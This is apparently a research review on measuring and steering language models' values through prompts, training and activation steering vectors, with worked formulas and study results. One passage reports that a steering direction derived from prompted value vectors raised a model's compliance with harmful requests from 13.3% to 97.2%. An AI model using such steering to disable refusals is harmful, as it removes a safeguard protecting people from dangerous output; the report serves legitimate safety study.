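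More than one explanation can apply to the same model. The answers about life expectancy suggest a problem with the instrument, because the fact was the same in every context. The effect of stakes on medical confidentiality looks more like instability, provided that the rule in the table is correct. The shift towards security in an emergency could well be appropriate sensitivity to the situation.

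The first thing to check is whether different kinds of question agree within one setting, because if they don't, a shift between settings means little. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) sets out a strict version of this check for models that estimate what a person would prefer among flights, apartments or hotel rooms. It tests whether one set of dollar values can reproduce the model's average answers to several kinds of question. Suppose a model's answers imply that one hotel room is worth $200 to someone and another is worth $150. At prices of $180 and $140, the first room leaves a surplus of $20 and the second $10, so the model should predict that the person takes the first. If it predicts the second, no single set of values fits both answers, and the model's answers to at least one kind of question are wrong about the person. Passing the test would show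 only that the answers are consistent, because a model could overvalue sea views by the same amount in every kind of question.

To separate a model's priorities from its guesses about an audience, researchers could also keep the task fixed, for example writing a newspaper column, and change only what the prompt says about the readers. If the recommendations shift toward the readers' views as much as they shift when the genre changes, the genre effect probably comes from guesses about what people want to hear.

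Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi recommend testing adaptation and invariance separately. A developer can test both with a small grid of prompts that ask a model the savings question in two settings and two wordings, with and without the debts. Someone then scores how strongly each answer recommends giving the money away.

| Setting (illustrative scores) | Wording | No debts | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
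| Private advice | First | +6 | +1 |
| Private advice | Second | +5 | +2 |
| Newspaper column | First | +5 | +1 |
| Newspaper column | Second | +4 | 0 |

The debts lower the average from +5 to +1, which is the right direction. The column scores one point lower than private advice on average, but rewording the question also moves each score by one point. With only two wordings, the developer can't tell whether the setting made a difference. The developer should add more wordings before deciding that the model needs a separate profile for newspaper columns.

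## Steering a model with stated values and strengths

A developer who has measured a model's advice on the savings question may want different advice, such as a mildly benevolent reply. Steering to an intensity means producing a reply whose measured score matches the requested one. This is harder than moving the score in the right direction. Suppose the model's usual reply scores +2 for benevolence and the developer asks for +4. A steered reply that scores +8 is more benevolent, but it is four points from the target, twice as far as the usual reply.

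### Missing the target and changing other things

Steering can also change a reply in ways nobody asked for. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures these side effects separately from miscalibration. Miscalibration is how far the reply overshoots or falls short in the requested direction, as a share of the requested movement. Side effects are movement in other directions, as a share of the actual movement.

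Suppose the usual reply scores +2 for benevolence and 0 for hedonism, the developer asks for +6 and 0, and the steered reply scores +5 and −3. The requested movement is (4, 0) and the actual movement is (3, −3), so

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|4 - 3|}{4} = 0.25, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.71.$$

The benevolence score alone makes this look like a near miss, but the reply moved as far against hedonism as it moved towards benevolence.

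Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts with changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.72, about the same as in the example. Telling models to change nothing else didn't solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the closest one worked better but took many more model calls. Fixed formulas measured all four features, so an unreliable judge can't explain the side effects. Applying these measures to values requires scores in comparable units, which VALUEFLOW's scores for different values don't have.

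Reaching a chosen strength also requires calibration, because a word such as "slightly" has no fixed place on a judge's scale. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for personality traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. They used a controller that alters a model's internal activations with adjustable strength. They measured the average trait score, from 0 to 100, on ten questions at several controller strengths, fitted a rising curve to the results, and used it to find the strength that should produce each target score. On ten new questions, Qwen3-8B averaged sycophancy scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 for targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80.

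Across seven traits, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points for the three models tested. These figures cover only the requests that the fitted curve could reach, 14 to 22 of the 28 for each model. The targets are also averages over many replies. An average of 60 could come from replies at 20 and 100, so a user who asks one question may get a reply far from the target.

A developer who steers by prompt could calibrate the same way, by measuring the average score each phrase produces for a given model and value.

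### Ten models and four strengths

Kim and colleagues tested prompts on a much larger set of values, 32 in all. They put 500 questions from five existing collections to ten models, all released by 2025. They steered the models towards and away from the values at four requested levels, written as −2 ("strongly rejects"), −1 ("slightly rejects"), +1 ("slightly values") and +2 ("strongly values").

One kind of prompt stated the value directly, for example by telling the model that it was a person who strongly values the welfare of people close to them. The other kind implied it with three sample texts that a user had supposedly written or agreed with. For a target of −2, the samples came from texts that scored between −10 and −7 in the VALUEFLOW database. The ranking-based evaluator then scored each reply, and the team compared it with the same model's unsteered reply:

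$$\Delta = s_{\text{steered}} - s_{\text{default}}$$

This measures how far a reply moved. The four levels have no exact scores, so there is no target from which to measure the reply's distance. The experiment can show that "strongly" has more effect than "slightly", but not that "slightly" has the right effect.

The models fell into three groups.

| Response to steering | Models | Typical result |
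|---|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Little movement, especially for negative targets |
| Moderate | Qwen3 32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1 | Clear positive shifts, moderate negative ones |
| Strong | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 32B | Large shifts both ways, including away from benevolence and universalism |

Sample texts left the models in the same order but made the largest shifts smaller.

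The results also depended on the value. The models expressed more support for hedonism and most of the rights on the list when asked to, but were hard to steer towards negative targets for them. Steering mostly lowered support for security, because the models' usual replies already supported it strongly. This is a ceiling effect, since a reply at +8 can rise by only two points however well the model follows the request.

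Conformity hardly moved in either direction, perhaps partly because of how the request was worded. On another set of questions, models that Kim and colleagues told to reject conformity still gave replies that averaged +4.7. When the prompt told them to reject its two narrower parts, obeying rules and not upsetting others, the average fell to −1.7. For benevolence, naming the parts made little difference (−3.7, compared with −3.3 for the direct request). A developer who can't steer a model on a broad value could therefore try naming its narrower parts before concluding that steering doesn't work.

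A small shift can also come from a refusal. One test question, which closely resembles the savings question, asks whether to donate to a charity or keep the money for a personal luxury. When the prompt assigned the role of someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, GPT-4.1 chose the luxury, Phi-4 suggested dividing the money, and Claude declined to play the role. Qwen3 chose to donate, explaining that its values required it to act against the interests of the people it cared about. That answer is odd, but it doesn't clearly contradict the prompt, because a charity may help only strangers.

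Across the whole test, refusals became more common as the target became more negative. Claude refused especially often when the target opposed benevolence or universalism. Phi-4 rarely refused, but its answers still hardly moved toward the target. Developers should count refusals separately because they may want a model to refuse in an advice service but not in a program that simulates selfish characters.

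Steering moved the scores about as far on questions unrelated to the value as on related ones. A model instructed to value benevolence may therefore bring it into answers where it isn't relevant, which is a practical reason to check whether a value applies to a question before steering.

### Why a profile isn't a set of independent dials

A value profile contains several values, so Kim and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for more than one at once. With two similar values, the effects roughly added up, and asking for more of one than the other changed the two scores in about that proportion. With two opposed values, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. For example, when the models were asked to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one score typically fell a lot, while the other fell less or rose slightly.

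With five values, the team requested +2 for one, +1 for two, −1 for one and −2 for one, then varied which value got which level. The value with +2 largely determined the result. Negative requests usually weakened support for a value without turning it into opposition. When universalism had +2 and benevolence had −2, universalism usually prevailed and kept benevolence closer to neutral. When universalism had +2, conformity could fall even if its requested level was positive.

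One set of example replies suggests a reason: a choice between a luxury and a charity gives a model plenty of opportunity to favor pleasure but very little to reject novelty. The profile was strongly for pleasure, slightly for achievement and power, slightly against independence and strongly against novelty. All six models shown kept the luxury and gave the charity nothing.

For a profile to work as a set of independent dials, each request would have to move only its own score, and by the same amount whatever the other requests were. Similar values fail the first condition. If that were the only problem, a developer could correct for it. Suppose one unit of request for benevolence raises benevolence by 3 points and universalism by 2, and one unit for universalism does the reverse. To raise benevolence by 3 points and leave universalism alone, the developer solves

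$$3b + 2u = 3, \qquad 2b + 3u = 0,$$

which gives $b = 1.8$ and $u = -1.2$. The correction asks the model to value benevolence while rejecting a closely related value. This is the kind of combination in which the positive request tends to override the negative one, so universalism would probably still rise.

The second condition fails because the effect of a request for one value depends on which value has the strongest request. A fixed table of corrections can't account for that, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five values at four levels each have 1,024 combinations, and ten values have more than a million. Testing only the profiles that a service will use is more realistic.

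Schwartz's theory predicts some interaction between values. But some people rate both benevolence and power highly, and a model that follows only the most strongly requested value will represent them badly.

### Predicting the opinions of groups

Kim and colleagues also tested whether value profiles help a model predict what groups of people think. They used OpinionQA, which contains survey questions with answers from American demographic groups. For each of 22 groups, they took 5% of the data and scored the values in the answers, giving more weight to answers that were closer in meaning to each value. They then prompted the model with this profile to predict the group's most common answer to other questions. For comparison, they used a prompt that only named the group.

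| Model | Accuracy with group named | Accuracy with profile | Largest gain, in points | Categories that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.6% | 59.1% | Income, +4.3 | None |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% | Religion, +12.9 | Region −3.1, income −2.8, education −1.3 |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8% | 59.1% | Race, +11.5 | Region −3.8, education −2.6, ideology −1.1, party −0.9 |

The averages improved for all three models, but accuracy fell in seven of the 24 combinations of model and category. The biggest gains came where naming the group had worked worst. For racial groups, for instance, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 42.8% without a profile to 52.5% with one. The profile may have helped mainly by giving the model something to use besides a racial or religious label.

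The profile prompt also had an advantage unrelated to values, because it drew on a sample of the group's own answers. Giving the model those answers directly would show whether converting them into values helps. Without that comparison, the experiment supports using a profile only when the alternative is a label alone, and after checking each group separately.

### Matching replies to one person's values

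Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested steering models towards individual people's value profiles. They used survey answers from 959 Americans and chose eight profiles for each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, all from people who had that value as their top priority. They selected these 152 profiles to differ from one another as much as possible, so unusual profiles are more common in the test than in the population.

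Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios that set two values against each other. In one, a person could spend six months on an independent project about street vendors, but elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins depend on their help. Other models checked that both sides were defensible. Most scenarios supplied material for steering, and 132 remained for the final test. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 132 test scenarios for every profile, which produced 20,064 replies per personalised condition.

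In four of the eight conditions, the model received no personal information, the person's demographic details, their full value profile, or a short prompt naming the two target values and the low-priority values selected for the question. The other four used activation steering, which adds a direction for each target value to the model's internal activations, or extra training, each with and without the short prompt.

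The extra training combined low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with direct preference optimisation (DPO). LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. DPO uses pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a separate set of weights for each value, using about 137 pairs in which the preferred reply expressed that value.

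A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the values in each reply from 1 to 6. A second judge, GPT-4o, scored how well the reasoning supported the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Spearman correlation with profile | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Demographic details | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
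| Activation steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 |
| Relevant values in prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Extra training | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| Extra training and prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

Demographic details such as age, gender, ethnicity and party made almost no difference, so they were poor substitutes for a person's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the short prompt's advantage over the full profile to both selecting relevant values and contrasting high priorities with low ones. The model seems to need the low priorities as well as the high ones. In a separate run, removing the low-priority values reduced the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as with the full profile.

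The benefit of extra training depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, the short prompt alone reached a correlation of 0.541, and training raised this only to 0.593. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the team could steer only by prompt, the full profile reached 0.214 and the short prompt 0.354. A developer whose model follows instructions well may not need to train it.

The fall in logic is harder to interpret. When 52 people rated a sample of the replies, their average logic score fell from 4.10 without personalisation to 3.88 with training and the prompt, while the judge's fell from 3.97 to 3.41 on the same sample. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalises values it disfavours. With the short prompt alone, replies steered towards personal goals such as achievement scored 3.68 for logic, while those steered towards social goals such as caring scored 3.86. But it may also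 be harder to argue well for leaving people who need help. The human ratings aren't enough to separate these explanations, because raters agreed only weakly (kappa 0.10) and saw no replies from activation steering, where logic fell furthest.

Alignment was generally weaker for people who put power or achievement first.

| Person's top value | No personalisation | Extra training and prompt | Gain |
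|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance (power over people) | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Resources (power through wealth) | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe these values as the hardest to steer towards, and suggest that the model's cautious, prosocial tendencies interfere. But for people who put dominance or resources first, the correlation rose by more than the average of 0.39. It started below zero, so the problem for them is mostly the model's starting point. The description fits achievement better, since both its final score and its gain were low.

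Human readers noticed only a small change in the values the replies expressed. In a second study, 51 people rated from 1 to 6 how strongly replies emphasised particular values. The short prompt raised the average for the target values by 0.19 points, from 4.44 to 4.62 after rounding, and left the averages for other values almost unchanged. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.48.

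The Spearman correlation can rise sharply despite this small difference, because a slight change in emphasis can reverse the order of two values with nearly equal scores. The study shows that the short prompt moves replies in the intended direction, but it does not show that users would find the replies much closer to their values. It also left out extra training and activation steering, so no human readers checked the values in the replies with the highest correlations.

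### Steering over a conversation

All these experiments score single replies, but the effect of an instruction can fade over a conversation. Kim and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at the start of a conversation to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence. They then asked 100 questions in random order without repeating the instruction, and ran each condition 50 times. The scores drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the models had been told to reject benevolence.

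Users may also push against the steering. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user in ten-turn conversations. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power. They steered three assistant models with a prompt or through the models' activations, and also tried versions of both methods that adapted during the conversation. They measured values with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to estimate value scores from a model's internal activations.

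Without steering, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the user and the assistant pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's own lean won in 39 of 48 cases, whether that was the user or the assistant. A side won if the difference between the two value scores, averaged over the conversation, fell on its side of zero. But the zero point depends on the average scores of the probe's training texts. If the probe scores conversations of this kind as slightly more favourable to self-direction than they are, the count exaggerates the effect of the model's lean. Liscio and colleagues didn't test this by comparing the probe's scores with human judgements.

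The changes from turn to turn depend less on where zero lies. In one condition, a prompt steered Qwen3-14B towards self-direction while the user argued for security. The difference in favour of self-direction was 2.10 in the first reply and between about 0.1 and 0.4 in every later reply. The average still counted as a win for the assistant's prompt, although most of the effect had disappeared by the second reply.

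Prompted replies stayed fluent but often drifted back when the prompt went against the model's own leaning, and reminding the model after signs of drift didn't reliably prevent this. Replies produced with activation steering drifted back less but sometimes became endlessly repetitive. When steering pushed Qwen towards security against the user's wishes, the coherence score was 21.5 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering. Repetitive text is easy to spot, but a developer would need to score later turns to notice drift in a fluent conversation.

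Some drift may be appropriate, for instance if the person with the savings doesn't mention the debts until the fifth turn. A test of persistence should therefore keep the relevant facts fixed while the user repeats a preference or changes the subject.

### When the judge and the prompt share definitions

Steering experiments can be circular, because the same material often appears in both the steering prompt and the test that scores the model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh put definitions of the target values in the steering prompt, and their judge also uses definitions of Schwartz's values. A model could raise its score by paraphrasing a definition, for example by recommending the watch and adding that devotion to the people one cares about matters most. The judge's instructions are to ignore the names of values and rate the substance of the advice. This reduces the risk, but a paraphrase can still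 look like part of the reasoning.

The relevance classifier adds another overlap because it helps choose the target values and also determines which values count in the final correlation. If it wrongly marks tradition as relevant, the prompt may push the reply towards tradition, and the reply will then score higher for expressing it.

VALUEFLOW has similar overlaps between steering and scoring. The direct prompts describe each value in words close to the definition given to the judge. The sample texts for steering come from the same database as the anchor texts for scoring. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, also belongs to the group of models that appeared most steerable.

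Some overlap between the prompt and the judge is unavoidable, because the score would be useless if they defined benevolence differently. The developer still needs to check whether the score reflects more than shared wording, for example by using a scorer built separately from the prompt. Abbo and Belpaeme steered an uncensored 13-billion-parameter model with a prompt that only named the value, then scored the replies with a classifier trained on ValueNet's human labels. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when replies add a value or keep it present. It rose from 0.57 with a neutral prompt to 0.83 with the steering prompt. The classifier makes many mistakes (an F1 score of 0.66), but shared definitions can't explain the gain. Conformity improved least, by 0.10, and Kim and colleagues also found it hard to steer, using other models and another scorer.

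Using a judge model from another company also helps. *MetaSteer* points out that steering studies typically rely on one judge, sometimes from the same model family that supplied the training data.

The concern in *MetaSteer* (2026) applies to the best result in the experiment on individual profiles, where GPT-4o wrote the full-length training replies and GPT-4o-mini scored the values in the output.

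*PERSONA* (2026), a study of steering personality traits, checked its judge against three human experts, who rated 200 replies. The experts' ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the judge's, and a judge from another organisation did equally well. That is far above the 0.48 for values, but the replies ranged from those steered against a trait to those steered strongly towards it, and large differences are easier to agree on.

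Developers can also test the judge by taking an unsteered reply and adding a sentence that paraphrases the definition of benevolence but doesn't change the advice. If the score rises about as much as it does under steering, the judge is probably rewarding the wording. Another useful test is to have the judge score incoherent text. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), stronger activation steering kept raising a judge's score for the target concept even after the output was no longer coherent.

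Changing the judge's definition of a value gives only limited evidence about whether steering is robust. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 safety judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition differed from how they already judged safety. If a benevolence score stays the same under a new definition, the steering may be robust, or the judge may not have applied the definition.

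The most direct check is to count how many replies recommend each option. This can't measure strength, but it depends much less on the values mentioned in a reply. The scenarios that Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote suit this check well because each has two sides that express different values. For the savings question, a developer would count how often the steered model recommends the charity. A reply that praises generosity but recommends the watch would count as a failure.

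## Steering a model through directions in its activations

A developer can also steer a model by changing numbers inside it while it writes, rather than by putting the value in its prompt. A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each token, every layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, and passes an updated list to the next layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each list has 3,584 numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the developer adds to the activations to strengthen or weaken a trait.

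### From paired texts to a vector

To build a vector for benevolence, a developer collects pairs of texts in which one expresses benevolence and the other doesn't. The model reads them all, and the developer records its activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages, and a program adds a multiple of it as the model writes:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{expressed}} - \bar{a}_{\text{not expressed}}, \qquad a' = a + \alpha v$$

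Here $a$ is the original list of activations, $a'$ is the steered list and $\alpha$ is the multiplier.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. If they average (3, 1) for the benevolent texts and (1, 1) for the others, the vector is (2, 0). If the activations are (0, 4) while the model answers the savings question, a multiplier of 1.5 changes them to (3, 4), and −1.5 changes them to (−3, 4). The second number stays the same because its average was the same for both sets of texts.

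The texts can come from several sources. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used candidate responses to their scenarios, pairing one that strongly expressed a value with one that didn't. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, had models answer 26,334 real chatbot requests, then used another model to sort the replies by whether they expressed each value. Researchers can also turn the texts into a vector in several ways. For VISPA, Zheng and colleagues tried averaging, finding the main pattern of variation between the two sets, and training a classifier to tell them apart.

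With any of these methods, the vector can pick up any consistent difference between the two sets, including irrelevant ones. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security. Of the 25 most frequent content words in each set, 22 were missing from the other set's list. Words such as "online", "digital" and "financial" were common only in the texts with the value, so a vector built from the two sets would partly represent talk about computers and money.

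In the ConVA method, GPT-4o rewrites each positive text so that the characters act on the opposite value but the scene and sentence structure stay the same. For benevolence, one text might describe someone giving their savings to the neighbours, and the other the same person refusing to. Matching the texts this way reduced the number of unshared words for security from 22 to 8, and vectors from the matched texts steered better.

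### The multiplier as a signed number

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied steering to economic games, such as sharing out a sum of money. Its multiplier steers the model towards a trait when positive, steers it away when negative, and has no effect at zero.

A multiplier of 0 leaves the model's usual reply unchanged, and that reply may not be neutral. If the usual answer to the savings question scores +2 for benevolence, it still scores +2 at a multiplier of 0. The effect of a negative multiplier depends on the paired texts. The negative texts in ConVA express the opposite value, so subtracting the vector should move a reply towards that opposite value. When the negative texts merely lack the value, subtracting the vector moves a reply past indifference, producing something that neither set of texts contained.

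The multiplier is also hard to interpret without knowing the vector's length. Han and colleagues used a multiplier of 4 on vectors of their original length. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, scaled one type of vector to a length of 1 and got the best results with multipliers of about 15 to 20, beyond which accuracy fell. Han and colleagues found that larger multipliers raised scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire but lowered them on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They chose the largest multiplier that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points.

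ConVA calculates the amount separately for each token. It uses a classifier that estimates, from the activations $e$, the probability that the text expresses the value:

$$P(e) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot e + b)}}$$

(The $e$ at the base of the exponent is the usual constant.) The steering vector is $w$ scaled to a length of 1. The program adds just enough of it to raise the probability to a threshold $P_0$:

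$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1 - P_0} - (w \cdot e + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose $w \cdot e + b$ is 0.2, a probability of 55%, and $w$ has a length of 2. A probability of 90% requires a value of about 2.2, so the program adds $(2.2 - 0.2)/2 = 1.0$ units of the vector. If the probability is already above 90%, it adds nothing. Adding only what is needed limits the damage to the text, but the threshold applies to the classifier's confidence that the value is present, so a developer can't use it directly to request mild benevolence.

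ConVA also has a gate, a separate model that switches steering off for questions unrelated to the value. On four MMLU subjects, steering reduced accuracy from 47.6% to 27.2% without the gate and to 45.5% with it. Three people judged that ConVA's replies prioritised the requested value in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 52% for vectors from simple averages and 30% to 43% for prompts. The test used Llama-2-7b-chat, an old and small model, and newer models may follow prompts better.

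Kim and colleagues had less success with Qwen3-32B. They built vectors from the definitions of Schwartz's values and tried multipliers from −10 to +10, but even the largest effects in each direction gave only limited control over intensity. They also trained a small network to convert VALUEFLOW's value embeddings into an adjustment to the model, and its effect was weak too.

The form of the test may explain part of the difference between these studies. In Han and colleagues' experiments, vectors from unprompted replies raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.74 points on a scale from 1 to 6, about a third of the range. When the same model answered in its own words, a judge's scores rose by only 0.98 points on a scale from 0 to 10. VALUEFLOW scores written replies, so a vector that works well on a questionnaire could look weak in its tests. A developer who wants to steer the advice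 a model gives should choose the multiplier by scoring samples of that advice.

### Angles between vectors

A developer who has a vector for each value can also check whether the vectors' directions match Schwartz's circle. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

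Jin and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7b-chat, values from the same region of Schwartz's circle of values tended to have similar vectors, but so did some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. They conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with the human one.

Another possible explanation is that all the vectors share a component unrelated to any particular value, such as an approving tone. Suppose the vectors for two opposing values are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first number is the shared component and the second distinguishes the values. Their cosine similarity is

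$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = 0.8,$$

so they look alike. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. Jin and colleagues describe comparing the vectors directly, so a shared component could be hiding the opposition between security and self-direction.

### Steering Geometry

Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average before they compared vectors. They used 20 values, the 19 narrower ones plus "objectivity", a form of universalism. Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity between two values $k$ steps apart is

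$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k).$$

Caring for people close to oneself and concern for all people are neighbouring values, so their predicted similarity is 0.95. The predicted similarity is 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for values ten steps apart. The team measured the fit with the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual similarities for all 190 pairs of values.

The team assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that doesn't. Nearly all came from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled for values, and a language model wrote the second answer. For each value, the team sampled 200 examples, using some to build the vectors and the rest to test them.

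The study compared seven steering methods. Four start from differences between activations, as in the averaging recipe. The other three start from the output and search for a change that makes the desired answer more likely. The study measured steering by how much more often a model picked the answer that expressed the value.

| Method | Starts from | Fit with circle, Qwen3.5-9B | Steering gain, points | Fit with circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Steering gain, points |
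|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA (simple averaging) | Activations | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Output | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Output | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

On Qwen, most of the methods steered about equally well, but only those that start from activations fitted the circle better than the model's unsteered activations did (0.22). On Llama, three of the activation methods also steered much better than the rest, so ODESteer allows a fairer comparison. Its gain was similar to those of the output methods, but it fitted the circle clearly better.

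Abootorabi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method searches for. An average of activations reflects how the model represents the texts. A method that optimises the output can use any direction that changes the answer, and a space with thousands of dimensions may contain many that have little to do with the value.

The fit was better in larger models of the same family. With CAA, it rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.46 in the largest. The fit was worse after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 0.51 to 0.33 with SAS and from 0.46 to 0.24 with CAA. Most people use tuned models, so the lower figures are more relevant to developers.

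The data may also exaggerate the fit. Many of the arguments are labelled with several values, so an argument for protecting a neighbour's family could contribute to the vectors for both caring and security. If neighbouring values often label the same arguments, their vectors will be similar partly because they come from similar texts. When the team preferred examples with a single label, the fit on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. The fit of the unsteered activations fell too, which the team takes as a sign that the change in the sample caused the drop. But those activations came from the same texts, so having fewer shared labels would lower their fit as well. About half of the examples in the new sample still had several labels.

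The reported p-value, below $10^{-13}$, is too low because its calculation treats the 190 similarities as independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. A fairer test would shuffle the order of the values around the circle many times and count how often a random order fits as well. Even so, the gap between the two groups of methods appeared on both models and persisted with a fresh sample and with a full paraphrase of the texts. It also appeared with Moral Foundations Theory, where the activation methods gave more similar vectors to foundations from the same broad family.

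### Effects on other values

If the angles between vectors matter, steering towards caring should improve accuracy on concern for all people more than accuracy on power. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19. Some vectors have a strong effect whichever value is measured, and some values are easy to improve, so the team subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average improvement.

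They then grouped the results by distance around the circle and checked whether the effect declined steadily from neighbours to opposites. A score of 1 means a perfectly steady decline. On Qwen, the activation methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the output methods between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, while the output methods had negative scores, meaning they tended to help distant values more than near ones.

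Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. But the subtraction makes both effects relative, as it does with centred survey scores. Suppose steering towards caring raises accuracy by 12 points on concern for all people and by 4 points on power, and the change expected from the averages is 8 points for each. The adjusted effects are then +4 and −4, although accuracy on power has risen. To find out whether steering makes a model less supportive of power, a developer needs the unadjusted changes.

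They also argue that a method's fit with the circle predicts these side effects better than its steering gain does, but the evidence is thin. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the correlations with one measure of side effects were 0.84 for fit and 0.78 for gain, too small a difference to establish from 14 cases. The difference was larger, at 0.18, on a measure that considers only the order of the effects.

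### Values with and without a prompt

Researchers can collect the positive texts by prompting a model to hold a value or by waiting for it to express the value unprompted. Han and colleagues used both methods to build prompted and intrinsic vectors for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, and found that the two kinds overlap only partly. For each value, they separated the direction that the two vectors share from the direction in which the vectors differ.

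The shared directions reproduced much of Schwartz's circle. A two-dimensional map of the ten directions captured 72.5% of the variation between them, and values from the same region appeared near one another. The fit was good for the circle's four broad regions ($R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7) and better than chance for the ten individual values. The directions in which the two vectors differ did not form this circle.

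The differences between the prompted and intrinsic vectors still affect steering. After its component along the intrinsic vector was removed, each prompted vector still raised questionnaire scores by 1.62 points, compared with 2.21 for the full vector. When the component along the prompted vector was removed from the intrinsic vector instead, the remainder raised scores by only 0.47 points, down from 1.74.

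The prompted vectors seem to differ from the intrinsic ones largely by making models more likely to obey instructions. The difference between the two pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. Han and colleagues averaged these differences and used the average to steer models that were asked for harmful content under a prompt encouraging compliance. On one set of requests, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. Steering with prompted vectors may therefore weaken a model's refusals as well as change its values.

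The part specific to prompts also made replies more repetitive. For achievement, words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal" became especially common. These words could inflate a judge's score, as paraphrased definitions could.

### Why working steering isn't enough

A steering vector moves a model along every difference it contains. If the benevolent texts are also warmer or more agreeable, adding the vector can raise a benevolence score by giving replies those qualities. In Steering Geometry, most positive answers give a reason for a proposal, while the alternatives give doubts about its cost, its evidence or the need for it. A vector that only made a model favour proposals would therefore raise accuracy on all 20 values. Subtracting averages removes this effect from the comparisons between values, but not from the gains in the table.

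Researchers usually compare a steering vector with no steering or with a random vector. Neither comparison can reveal this problem, because favouring proposals would beat both. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose comparing it with a vector built in the same way for a competing target:

$$\text{specificity} = Y(v_{\text{target}}) - Y(v_{\text{competitor}}),$$

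where $Y$ is the target's score in the steered reply. Suppose a benevolence vector raises the savings reply's benevolence score from +2 to +5. That looks like success, but if a power vector also raises it to +5, the specificity is 0 and the benevolence vector has no special connection to benevolence.

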